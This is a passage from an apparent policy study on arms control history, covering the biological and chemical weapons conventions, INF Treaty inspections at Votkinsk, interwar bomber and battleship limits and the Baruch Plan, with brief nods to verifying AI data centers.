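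Either way, low military utility looks like a secure explanation only for the United States. If restraint means keeping to a limit for years, the Soviet Union never showed any, because it signed a limit and ignored it from the start.

### The attempt to add inspectors

The Soviet revelations, together with the discovery of Iraq's biological program, persuaded many governments that the convention needed inspections. Negotiators began work on a protocol in 1995 and produced a draft that would have required states to declare relevant sites and accept visits, but the United States rejected it in July 2001.

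The Bush administration doubted that the protocol would catch cheaters. It also worried that inspectors would expose legitimate defensive research and companies' business secrets. Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts both problems together for biotechnology, where weapons work looks like ordinary research and companies everywhere use the same equipment. That September, *The New York Times* revealed secret American germ projects that the government considered defensive. Inspectors might well have asked about these projects, and other governments might not have accepted that they were defensive.

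Cross and Carus also write that states with large programs rarely kept big stocks of germ weapons, relying instead on plants that could produce and fill them when war came. An inspector could find an idle factory and no weapons, and the country might still be a few weeks from having them.

### Is it a taboo, or are the weapons just not much use?

Hardly anyone has used biological weapons in war since Japan did. Cross and Carus think this is mainly because the weapons are of little use. Only about two dozen countries have had organized programs since 1900, never more than ten at once, and scientists often proposed the programs with only vague ideas about how soldiers might use the results. Cross and Carus think states are happy to give up weapons that seem nearly useless, especially if they gain some diplomatic credit for it.

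The political scientist Michelle Bentley (2023), in *The Biological Weapons Taboo*, gives more weight to disgust. Disease is invisible, it invades the body, and victims can't run away from it, so biological warfare seems different in kind from other violence. Bentley cites the American diplomat James Leonard, who said the aim of supporting the convention was to get the taboo "on the books." Tucker (2002), in *In the Shadow of Anthrax*, also counts innate revulsion among the reasons states have so rarely used these weapons.

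Much of the evidence fits both views. Bentley sees the United States' decision not to restart its program when it learned about Biopreparat as a sign of the taboo's strength. But a government that considered the weapons useless wouldn't have restarted it either. Bentley thinks COVID-19 made biological warfare more repugnant, while Cross and Carus think it showed leaders how uncontrollable a contagious weapon would be. Both are probably right, since people's horror of epidemics comes largely from the difficulty of stopping them.

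Non-use is also weak evidence of uselessness. Nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, yet few people conclude that armies see no value in them. Cross and Carus's own figures put the peak at ten programs in the late 1970s, when the convention was already in force and the United States had publicly given up the weapons. That is awkward for both sides, because the taboo didn't stop those governments and they evidently thought the weapons might be useful.

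Separating the explanations requires cases where usefulness and disgust would lead to different decisions, and private deliberations can supply some. If the taboo governed the choice, officials who thought a germ weapon would work should have refused it anyway. In October 1969, Kissinger asked almost exactly this, whether moral grounds would stop the United States from using germs first even if it could hide the fact. Spiers replied that he could imagine circumstances for first use. The minutes don't record anyone calling the idea unthinkable. Officials mostly discussed revulsion as something other people felt, which would make the weapons a political liability.

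Toxins are poisons that living things produce, so they come from biology but act like chemicals, and they aren't contagious. Nixon's November order left their status unclear, and Kissinger commissioned a separate review in *National Security Study Memorandum 85*. One of his aides thought the government should judge them by their "relative utility as chemical weapons." The Joint Chiefs wanted to continue work on one incapacitating toxin. Nixon renounced all toxins in February 1970, even though he was keeping nerve gas. This seems to give Bentley's argument modest support, because Nixon would have found it embarrassing to keep weapons made from bacteria after announcing that the United States had given up germ warfare. But renouncing them wasn't much of a sacrifice, since the Chiefs saw little value in the rest of the toxin stock.

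Assassinations are evidence to the contrary. A toxin can kill one person quietly and leave the culprit uncertain, which makes it useful to a security service. Several have used toxins this way, according to Cross and Carus. These services went to great lengths to hide it, so the taboo probably made getting caught more damaging, but it didn't stop them when they had a use for the weapon.

The best test of the two views would be a germ weapon that worked quickly and stayed where its user wanted it. If biotechnology ever produced one, Cross and Carus's view implies that more states would start programs, while Bentley's implies that most would still refuse. Cross and Carus observe that programs haven't multiplied despite enormous advances in biology, but they also doubt that those advances have made the weapons more useful, so the observation doesn't settle the matter in their favor. If the weapons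 have become more useful and states are still declining them, that would be evidence for the taboo.

On the present evidence, Nixon gave up biological weapons more because they had little military use than because of the taboo against them. The taboo better explains what came afterwards, such as why every violator of the ban has lied about doing so. Cross and Klotz (2020), in *Twenty-first century perspectives on the Biological Weapon Convention*, credit the convention with strengthening the norm against biological weapons even though it has no means of enforcement.

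A general horror of poison also cannot explain why the two bans came 21 years apart. *Poison Weapons Taboo* traces this horror through many ancient and modern societies and attributes it to both biology and culture. It always extended to gas. Bentley warns against assuming that the chemical and biological taboos are the same, and germs may well disgust people more. But chemical weapons, which took longer to ban, also had a recognized battlefield use.

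### How chemical weapons lost their defenders

In the 1972 convention, states promised to keep negotiating about chemical weapons. That year Kissinger received a memo from an aide on seven possible treaties, and beside one of them, according to the State Department, he wrote, "How could we monitor?" A follow-up study listed in the State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976* looked at national supervisory committees, which relied on states to police themselves. Neither superpower could be confident in such a ban while the other had tens of thousands of tons of nerve and mustard gas. The talks dragged on, and in the 1980s President Ronald Reagan persuaded Congress to pay for new chemical weapons.

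From 1983 Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops, many of whom had poor protection. Gas helped Iraq stop infantry assaults and, in 1988, retake the Faw peninsula. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed thousands of civilians. Iraq had been a party to the Geneva Protocol since 1931. UN investigators confirmed that it was using gas, but the Security Council imposed no sanctions.

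So the value of chemical weapons in the 1980s depended on the victim. They worked very well against unprotected soldiers and civilians, but against an army with masks, suits and its own gas, they were likely to cause misery on both sides and give neither a clear advantage. The American and Soviet stockpiles were of doubtful use against each other, while the countries that might follow Iraq's example had much to gain from chemical weapons. A worldwide ban began to look like a good trade for the superpowers, for the same reason that had come up briefly in Kissinger's meeting in 1969.

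The American stockpile was also aging, and in 1985 Congress had ordered the destruction of most of it as a condition of building new weapons. When the Cold War ended, the Soviet army, which the gas was supposed to stop, began to leave Central Europe. On 1 June 1990 President George H. W. Bush and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to stop making chemical weapons and to cut their stocks to 5,000 tons each, with each side's inspectors watching. The accord never took effect, but it settled the main issue between the two biggest owners. In 1991 Bush gave up the right to retaliate with gas and dropped the American demand to keep a small reserve until every state able to make chemical weapons had joined the worldwide treaty.

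Low utility therefore also fits the chemical case, though less well. American officials lost interest in gas before the convention was finished, but Mauroni writes that Bush cancelled the offensive program in anticipation of the treaty. It is hard to tell how much Bush gave up gas because it had lost its value and how much because other countries would give it up too. Gorbachev announced in 1987 that the Soviet Union had stopped producing chemical weapons, but Soviet chemists continued to develop a new family of nerve agents, later known as Novichok.

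### What made inspectors possible

Iraq's gas attacks made it hard to argue for another ban without inspections. Gas had proved useful enough to tempt a government to cheat, and the Geneva Protocol had not stopped Iraq. Chemical weapons were also easier to inspect than biological ones, because a biological program could keep its essentials in a freezer. An army needs tons of gas, about eight per division per day by Vannoy's figure, so a chemical program requires production plants, filling lines and guarded bunkers, and leaves old munitions that someone has to count.

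The harder problem was the civilian chemical industry. Many ingredients of chemical weapons are also used to make ordinary products such as pesticides, inks and plastics, and companies feared that inspectors would take their trade secrets. But the large manufacturers decided to help, because they didn't want the public to associate them with Halabja and because they preferred a treaty they had helped write to a patchwork of export controls. Industry representatives advised the negotiators through the 1980s and met with governments at a large conference in Canberra in 1989. Companies also opened plants for trial inspections, which let negotiators learn what inspectors needed to see.

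The resulting convention grades inspectors' access. It sorts chemicals into three lists by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them, with the strictest rules for agents that have almost no civilian use. Governments declare the plants that make or use significant amounts, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit a selection of them. Inspectors must protect confidential information, and a company can cover equipment or documents unrelated to compliance.

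The convention uses challenge inspections to deal with secret sites. Any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory, and inspectors can arrive in the country on as little as 12 hours' notice. The accused state can't refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection.

In 1984 the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", when it could count on the Soviets to reject them. The Soviets accepted in 1987. American officials then began to think about foreign inspectors in their own secret facilities, and by 1991 the United States was asking for more protection for those facilities. The compromise, called managed access, lets the inspected state negotiate what inspectors see once they are inside, as long as it makes a real effort to answer their concerns. Chemical weapons posed the same trade-off between transparency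 and security, but the negotiators found a level of openness that both sides would accept.

Governments never had both the need for inspections of biological weapons and the opportunity to agree on them, as they did with chemical weapons. In 1972 the United States didn't value biological weapons enough to insist on inspectors. By 2001 more governments wanted inspectors, but nobody had shown that inspectors would find much. The chemical industry helped with the chemical convention, while American drug and biotechnology companies mostly lobbied against the proposed inspection protocol for biological weapons.

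### What the inspectors have and haven't done

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. Members declared about 72,000 metric tons of chemical agents, most of it Russian and American. They were supposed to destroy it within ten years, but the work was slow, expensive and unpopular with people who lived nearby. Russia destroyed the last of its declared stock in 2017, and the United States finished on 7 July 2023, at a depot in Kentucky. OPCW inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, the first time a treaty had achieved this for a whole category of weapons of mass destruction.

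States may not declare all their chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tons of chemicals, but inspectors found gaps in its declaration from the beginning. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin or chlorine in several attacks in 2017 and 2018. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors in, and the OPCW said there might be more than 100 sites to look at.

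Challenge inspections are meant to find hidden weapons, but no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested one, which is a serious gap. A government that requests one has to reveal what it suspects and perhaps how it knows. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the accused may wrongly appear innocent. Accusers have preferred to ask questions privately or publish their own intelligence. After a Novichok agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to confirm what the poison was, but not to inspect Russian laboratories. Nor did any member request a challenge inspection after a similar agent nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020.

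The inspectorate is better at establishing what happened in a chemical attack than at preventing one, and its findings can take years. In early 2024 OPCW investigators named the Islamic State group as responsible for a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Marea in 2015, as MP-IDSA's *CBW Magazine* (2024) reported. The delay was partly political, because the OPCW had no team for assigning blame until its members voted to create one in 2018, over Russian and Syrian objections.

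This is still an improvement on Sverdlovsk. Inspectors have interviewed witnesses, tested samples and published findings that Syria and Russia could deny but not suppress. Inspections also appear to have changed how states cheat. No state has been caught rebuilding a stockpile on the Cold War scale. Known violations have involved hidden remnants, small amounts of nerve agent for assassinations, and chlorine, which any country can buy for treating water. Part of the reason must be that large gas arsenals are of little value to modern armies, and the record isn't enough to tell how much of this would have happened without inspectors.

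### The two conventions in 2026

Both treaties are nearly universal. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties. Kiribati became the 189th party to the Biological Weapons Convention in May 2025, according to *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lele, 2025).

The war in Ukraine is straining the chemical convention. The United States accused Russia in May 2024 of using the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops, and the OPCW has since found a riot control agent in samples from the front. The convention bans riot control agents as a method of warfare. Russia denies using either.

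In April 2025, the US government said that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological weapons programs and reported concerns about Iran and China. Cross and Carus note that even if all four countries had programs, the total would be low by historical standards. They consider a biological arms race very unlikely because they think the weapons have little use, even though they say intelligence agencies are largely unable to detect a small covert program.

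Members of the biological convention set up a working group in 2022 to discuss verification and other ways to strengthen it. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. The convention still has no inspectorate. A state that suspects another of violating it can complain to the Security Council. Russia did so for the first time in October 2022, alleging that the United States was running a military biological program in Ukraine. Russia and China voted for an investigation, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten Council members abstained.

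## What made inspections acceptable in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles?

The INF Treaty gave American and Soviet inspectors the right to visit each other's missile bases, and the visits began in July 1988, more than four years before states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention. The INF Treaty was the first American treaty to put US inspectors on Soviet soil (Carnegie Endowment, 2007). Soviet governments had refused such visits for decades because they regarded them as spying.

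The missiles hardly changed between 1983, when talks about them collapsed, and 1987, when the two governments agreed to scrap them all. The inspection plans and the politics changed a great deal, so the case gives some idea of which of the two mattered more.

### Why satellites weren't enough

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its older missiles aimed at Western Europe with the SS-20, which carried three warheads and had a range of about 5,000 kilometers. NATO responded in late 1979 with its "dual-track" decision. It offered talks on reducing these missiles while planning to place 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe from December 1983, according to the history in the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

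All three weapons traveled on mobile launchers. Under SALT I, satellites had counted silos, which don't move. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US arms control agency, pointed out in 1987 that a mobile launcher can move often and at night. A satellite photograph of nine launchers at one base can't show whether they are the same nine photographed somewhere else the week before.

Satellites also couldn't count missiles in storage. The Soviet Union later declared 826 missiles with ranges above 1,000 kilometers, and 356 of them were not deployed. Finally, the Soviets were building the SS-25, a long-range mobile missile that the treaty would not ban. It looked much like the SS-20, so analysts could confuse the two even in a sharp photograph.

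### From "anytime, anywhere" to a short list of sites

The first round of formal talks opened in 1981. President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled all of its own. The Soviets proposed a ceiling of 300 missiles and aircraft on each side, with British and French forces counted toward the Western total, and no new American missiles in Europe. They walked out on 23 November 1983, as the American missiles were arriving.

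Coe and Vaynman blame the failure on the trade-off between transparency and security. In their account, the United States demanded "anytime, anywhere" inspections in this first round, and the Soviets refused because inspectors would also learn the strengths and weaknesses of permitted weapons. But the two sides disagreed so much about numbers that even perfect inspections wouldn't have produced a treaty in 1983.

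The dating of the American demand is also doubtful. Coe and Vaynman's source for it is a newspaper article from March 1987, the same month the United States presented a draft treaty with a comprehensive inspection plan. The United States seems to have kept asking for sweeping access well into the second round, and to have reconsidered only when the Soviets stopped refusing.

American officials had serious second thoughts because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth aircraft, advanced radar and manufacturing methods. Officials nicknamed the American position the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviets inspect a Kellogg's cereal factory. Coe and Vaynman report that the CIA recommended having no on-site inspections. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, wrote in his memoir that accepting the same monitoring as the Soviets "began to look like a very expensive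 trade off."

The Soviet leadership had already changed its mind about inspections under Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986 on inspections of conventional forces, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would discover how weak and disorganized Soviet divisions in Europe were and "see all that shame." The political members outvoted him. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze called the American demands "harmless enough" and later wrote that the old secrecy was mostly an effort to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies."

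Akhromeyev's objection shows that "security" can mean different things to a government and its army. An enemy could exploit disorganized divisions, but Gorbachev's circle decided that the main danger was embarrassment to the generals. Inspections would also help Gorbachev find out what his own arms industry was doing. The information at risk had not changed, but the people now deciding had less reason to protect it.

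In October 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik and agreed that each side could keep missiles carrying 100 warheads, none of them in Europe. The Soviets also accepted intrusive inspections in principle. By 1987 they sometimes asked for more inspection than the Americans wanted. Their chief negotiator, Yuli Vorontsov, boasted that the United States would send inspectors only to a factory's gates, while the Soviet Union would let them inside. Some of this was probably bluff, but it left the Americans defending their own secrets. In November 1987, with the other terms settled, the two governments were still arguing about American sites that Washington wanted to exclude from inspection.

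The numerical limits had become simpler by then. In July 1987 Gorbachev agreed to eliminate all the missiles, including those with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometers. If each side had kept 100 warheads, an inspector who found an SS-20 would have had to work out whether it was permitted. With a limit of zero, any SS-20 found after the deadline was a violation.

American officials accepted the final plan even though they knew the Soviets could hide some violations under it. A few hidden SS-20 missiles would have mattered less than a few hidden bombs under a total nuclear ban, because each superpower kept thousands of other nuclear weapons.

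### How the inspections worked

Under the treaty, signed on 8 December 1987, each side began by giving the other a list of every missile and launcher, with the coordinates and a diagram of each site. Both sides updated their lists every six months. A missile had to be at a listed site or in transit between two of them, and no journey could last more than 25 days. Inspectors could therefore check a list instead of searching a continent, which made their job manageable.

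The table summarizes their rights, mostly from Richter, in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*.

| Inspection | What inspectors could do | What limited them |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (July and August 1988) | Count missiles and launchers at the listed sites | Teams of ten; no missile factories |
| Close-out | Confirm that a base had stopped all banned activity | One visit, within 60 days of the scheduled closure |
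| Short-notice | Choose a current or former site after arriving in the country | 20 visits a year at first, later 15, then 10; normally 24 hours each |
| Elimination | Watch the destruction of missiles and launchers | The owner first removed the warheads and guidance systems |
| Continuous monitoring | Check large shipments leaving one factory, day and night | Up to 30 inspectors, who had to stay outside |

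For a short-notice visit, a team gave 16 hours' warning of its arrival but named the site only after landing, between 4 and 24 hours later. The host then had one hour to stop missiles from leaving that site and nine hours to get the team there. Each side could make 185 of these visits over 13 years.

Other rules protected secrets. Inspectors could look only into spaces and containers large enough to hold a banned item. They brought cameras but couldn't use them. If they wanted a photograph, their escort took it with an instant camera, and each side kept a copy. Inspectors recorded facts and disagreements and left their governments to judge whether the other side was complying.

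American teams carried out 129 inspections in the first two months and Soviet teams 31, because the Soviet missiles were spread over many more sites. The inspections generally confirmed the data the two sides had exchanged. Richter adds that the teams learned a good deal about each other's forces, operations and doctrines. So the inspections revealed information, as both militaries had feared, but neither government thought that was reason enough to end the treaty.

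By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. These included 654 Soviet SS-20s, 234 American Pershing IIs and 443 American cruise missiles. Crews burned, crushed, exploded or cut up most of them, and each side could also dispose of up to 100 by launching them without warheads. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the American inspection agency eventually conducted 452 inspections, not including its permanent post at a Soviet factory, and escorted 270 foreign teams. The agency's budget was about $120 million a year.

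The inspections left one large gap because inspectors had no right to visit places that had never been on the list. A government could in theory have hidden missiles in an unlisted warehouse. But the treaty also banned flight tests, which satellites and other sensors could detect, and an army would probably lose confidence in missiles it could never test or practice with in the open.

### A sensor that measured 20 centimeters

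The hardest site was a factory at Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains, which had assembled SS-20s and was still assembling SS-25s. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters on similar rail cars. American inspectors needed to know that no canister held an SS-20, but opening every one would have revealed much more about the SS-25 than the Soviets would accept.

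Inspectors could distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25 by a small difference in size. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an official history hosted by FAS, the second stage of the SS-20 was 2.87 meters long and that of the SS-25 was 3.07 meters. Inspectors weighed and measured each rail car big enough to hold a banned missile, and could then X-ray it to see the length and diameter of the missile inside. The image was enough to tell the two missiles apart but revealed little about how the SS-25 worked. Inspectors of AI data centers would face a similar problem of checking compliance without revealing much else about what is inside.

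Eight times a year, the Americans could also choose a canister and have its end opened. They had to choose without knowing which canister might hold a banned missile, but the Soviets couldn't predict their choice.

The machine did not end all suspicion. The Soviets later complained that it recorded images several centimeters larger than the agreement allowed. Even a few centimeters mattered, since the arrangement was acceptable only because the machine showed so little.

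The Soviets received a matching inspection post at a factory in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until 1987. The United States chose the site for reciprocity, although there was less to check there. According to FAS, it was still a private factory with military secrets, and all its employees and senior managers had security training before the Soviets moved in.

The treaty still relied partly on satellites. For up to three years, either side could ask the other to open the roofs of the missile shelters at a base for long-range mobile missiles and display what was inside, so that satellites could see it. The other side had six hours to comply and had to leave the roofs open until twelve hours after the request.

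### Did the inspections produce the treaty?

The order of events does not fit neatly with the idea that inspections were the main obstacle. If they had been, the Soviets should have agreed after someone found a safer way to inspect. The Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratories for ways to monitor factory gates in late 1983, after the first round of talks had failed. Sandia began work on specific designs in 1986, and the Soviet leadership overruled its generals that summer, before the two sides had negotiated the details of the Votkinsk system.

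Toivanen (2017), in *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies*, concludes that the technical work on verification mattered, but only once the politics had shifted. The methods were ready before negotiators raised the subject. This account fits the dates better than Coe and Vaynman's suggestion that new procedures saved the talks.

NATO's decision to deploy missiles may well have shifted the politics. In early 1983 the United States had no comparable missiles in Europe to trade away. By November 1987 it had 429 deployed there, some of which could reach important Soviet targets within minutes. This gave the Soviet Union a reason to give up more than twice as many missiles as the United States did. But the deployment can't explain the timing by itself, because the Soviets initially responded by walking out of the talks and didn't accept a limit of zero until more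 than three years later.

Hundreds of thousands of people marched against the deployment in Bonn, London and The Hague in the autumn of 1983, but it went ahead. Protest may even have delayed an agreement, since the Soviets had little reason to make concessions to prevent a deployment that Western voters might stop anyway. On the other hand, Reagan's zero offer was partly a response to European opinion, and having made the offer, he would have found it awkward to refuse when Gorbachev accepted something very close to it. As with fallout in 1963, protest seems to explain what the treaty contained better than when it was signed.

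Gorbachev also had economic reasons to end the arms race. Scholars in the late 1980s estimated that the Soviet military took 15 to 17 percent of national output. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media interprets Gorbachev's later cuts in conventional forces as a sign both of reform and of an economy that could no longer support its army. Economic strain explains why he wanted arms control in general, but it explains this treaty less well, because the Soviet Union had already paid for the missiles and now had to pay to destroy them.

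Vaynman's theory is that each side's uncertainty about the other made a deal with intrusive inspections worth the risk. In December 1986, Gorbachev's advisers wrote memos about Reagan's falling popularity, his party's losses in the midterm elections and the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales to Iran. On 10 September 1987, Reagan's advisers met with him and argued about how much verification to demand and whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate.

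Vaynman's argument is convincing about the Americans. They wouldn't have needed inspectors at Votkinsk if they had been sure of Gorbachev, and they wouldn't have signed if they had been sure he would cheat. The argument is weaker about the Soviets, because Vaynman has to infer what their leaders made of the memos. The memos also came two months after Reykjavik, where the Soviets had already accepted inspections in principle, so they can't explain that decision. They might help explain Gorbachev's announcement on 28 February 1987 that he would sign a missile treaty without waiting for an agreement on Reagan's missile defense program.

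The most likely explanation is that a new Soviet leadership wanted an agreement, and the American missiles gave it something to gain from one. Whether the two governments could finish it then depended on inspections. Without the Soviet change of mind, the machine from Sandia would probably never have been installed at Votkinsk. But if inspectors had had no way to tell an SS-20 from an SS-25, Reagan would have had trouble defending the treaty in the Senate, and the Soviets would have had to expose the SS-25, which they meant to keep.

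### How the treaty ended

The right to inspect expired on 31 May 2001, as planned. The ban itself had no end date, but from then on each side had to rely on its own intelligence.

Russia was soon unhappy with the treaty. It complained that countries near its borders were building missiles that the treaty barred it from having. By March 2005 its defense minister had sounded out his American counterpart about a possible withdrawal, according to Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*. In 2007 Russia and the United States invited other countries to join the ban, but none did.

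In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia admitted that the missile existed but said it couldn't fly 500 kilometers. The treaty let a country test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. In 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said Russia had disguised its tests by firing the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, then over shorter distances from a mobile one. Each test looked legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

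In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister to argue that the missile complied with the treaty. American officials stayed away because a canister can't show how far a missile flies. Russia's main complaint against the United States was that American missile defense launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. The treaty's commission for resolving disputes settled neither complaint. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, suggest that governments should raise suspicions early and in private, because positions harden once an accusation is public. The advice is sensible, but American officials had raised their suspicions about the missile privately before 2014 without result.

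The United States detected the violation, but its only way to make Russia reverse it was to threaten to leave the treaty. Some American officials wanted to leave anyway because of China, which had never joined. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95 percent of China's land-based missile force would violate the treaty if China were a member. President Donald Trump gave Russian cheating as the reason for leaving, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, but he also complained about China. The withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019.

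After that, Russia said it would not deploy such missiles in any region unless the United States did so first. NATO dismissed the offer because it believed the 9M729 was already in service. In April 2024 the United States sent a launcher for intermediate-range missiles to the Philippines. That November Russia fired a new medium-range missile, the Oreshnik, at a defense plant in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. President Vladimir Putin called the strike a combat test, according to *Russia's New Oreshnik Ballistic Missile* from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

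Russia formally dropped its moratorium on 4 August 2025, citing American deployments, and has since stationed the Oreshnik in Belarus. European governments are now hurrying to build their own missiles, most due from 2027. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in YAC News' *NATO plans deep strikes on Russian bases and factories if attacked* (2026), the alliance's plans include strikes on bases, depots and arms factories inside Russia if it is attacked.

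## What separates the weapons that were restrained from those that were not?

In four of the five agreements, each side could check what the other was doing. Someone who studies only treaties can't tell whether this or any other condition helped to produce them, because it may have been just as common where no treaty was reached.

The choice of arms control failures to study can also mislead. Vaynman and Volpe tried to avoid picking convenient cases by examining every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in modern times. They left out technologies such as microprocessors and electric power, which states would gain little from limiting. No treaty limits these, so counting them would have made the theory look better. The useful failures involve weapons that governments had good reason to limit and seriously tried to, such as bombers in the 1920s and 1930s, the atomic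 bomb in 1946, and the multiple warheads that SALT I left unrestricted.

### Bombers and battleships

German airships and aircraft killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War. By the early 1930s many Europeans expected the next war to begin with the destruction of whole cities. Stanley Baldwin, a former and future British prime minister, told Parliament in November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through."

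Governments had been trying to restrict bombing since 1899, when a conference at The Hague banned dropping bombs from balloons for five years. Too few states ratified a 1907 renewal. In 1923 a commission of jurists drafted rules against bombing civilians to terrorize them, but the major powers never adopted them. At the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in 1932, the United States proposed abolishing bombers, but that also failed.

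The same governments had much more success with battleships. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The limits lasted until the end of 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it was leaving.

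Battleships were restrained even though admirals still considered them the core of a fleet, so low military utility can't explain the difference. Coe and Vaynman attribute it to how easily outsiders could observe the ships. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open. A French delegate remarked that it was hard to lay a keel "without the world knowing it", and the British Admiralty considered inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring guns. Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty was confident that they would notice a large one.

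Aircraft were much harder to monitor. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and in wartime an air force could convert the airliners themselves. A photograph of an airfield could show how many bombers an enemy had there, but not how many it held in reserve or how quickly its industry could build more. British officials thought military aircraft would have been easier to limit if their designs had developed differently from those of civil aircraft. American officials ruled out direct limits for much the same reason.

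Inspectors might have solved the problem. The Treaty of Versailles banned German military aircraft, and Allied officials supervised German disarmament in the early 1920s. Coe and Vaynman report that even the French admitted the supervision had worked. That overstates its success, because from 1925 Germany secretly trained military pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, where Allied inspectors couldn't go.

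Britain refused to accept similar supervision at home. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had sunk to a "dangerously low level", which was tolerable only as long as other countries didn't know. The First Lord of the Admiralty, who spoke of "the bareness of the cupboard", was worried about France as well as Germany. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaties of 1925 to help France if Germany attacked, and French inspectors would have discovered how little Britain could do to keep that promise. The United States similarly worried about what Japanese inspectors would learn about its defenses in the Philippines.

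There were other obstacles to limiting bombers. Britain wanted to keep using them to police its empire cheaply, and France didn't want to lose its military superiority over Germany, which was demanding equal rights. Hitler's government walked out of the conference in October 1933, and the conference might have failed even with perfect inspections. But these governments also had serious quarrels about navies, and they still agreed to limit the ships they could count.

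The battleship comes close to being a good test of Coe and Vaynman's explanation against Lamberth and Scharre's, because it was highly valued and rivals could monitor it safely. States reached a deal, as Coe and Vaynman would expect. But Lamberth and Scharre could reply that the deal only capped a valuable weapon and left every navy with enough battleships to fight a war.

### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, five months after the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United Nations set up a commission to bring atomic energy under international control. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan on 14 June, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

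Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every activity a country could use to make a bomb. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that turned them into bomb material, and be the only body allowed to do research on atomic explosives. It would license and inspect safer work, such as medical research.

The idea was to make inspection easier. An inspector at a national plant would have to work out whether it was producing fuel or bombs. If the Authority alone could legally run such plants, any other plant would be "an unambiguous danger signal", and the inspector would only have to find it. The later ban on intermediate-range missiles had the same advantage.

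Most of Baruch's plan came from a report that consultants including Robert Oppenheimer had written for the State Department that spring. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. He argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left no time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only when the whole system was working.

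Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the order of these steps favored the Americans. The plan began with a survey of raw materials, including Soviet ones. The United States could have learned a great deal from the survey and then abandoned the process, having given up very little.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a proposal that reversed the order. Under his treaty, states would stop making atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months, and pass laws within six months to punish violations, according to the press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Only the United States had stocks to destroy. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto. At the end of July, Gromyko said the importance of inspection was "greatly exaggerated", according to the newspaper item *Atomic Energy*.

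That autumn a Soviet physicist warned his government that it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Stalin then approved a proposal for inspection bodies within the Security Council system. But the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* points out that Stalin had begun a crash program in August 1945 to build a bomb, and that his interest in the talks doesn't mean he wanted an agreement. In late December the commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan couldn't pass the Security Council over a Soviet veto. The talks continued without result until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

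The commission's scientists found no technical reason to think effective control was impossible, according to a 1972 study for the U.S. Congress. The Soviet representative called this conclusion hypothetical because most of the information behind it came from the Americans.

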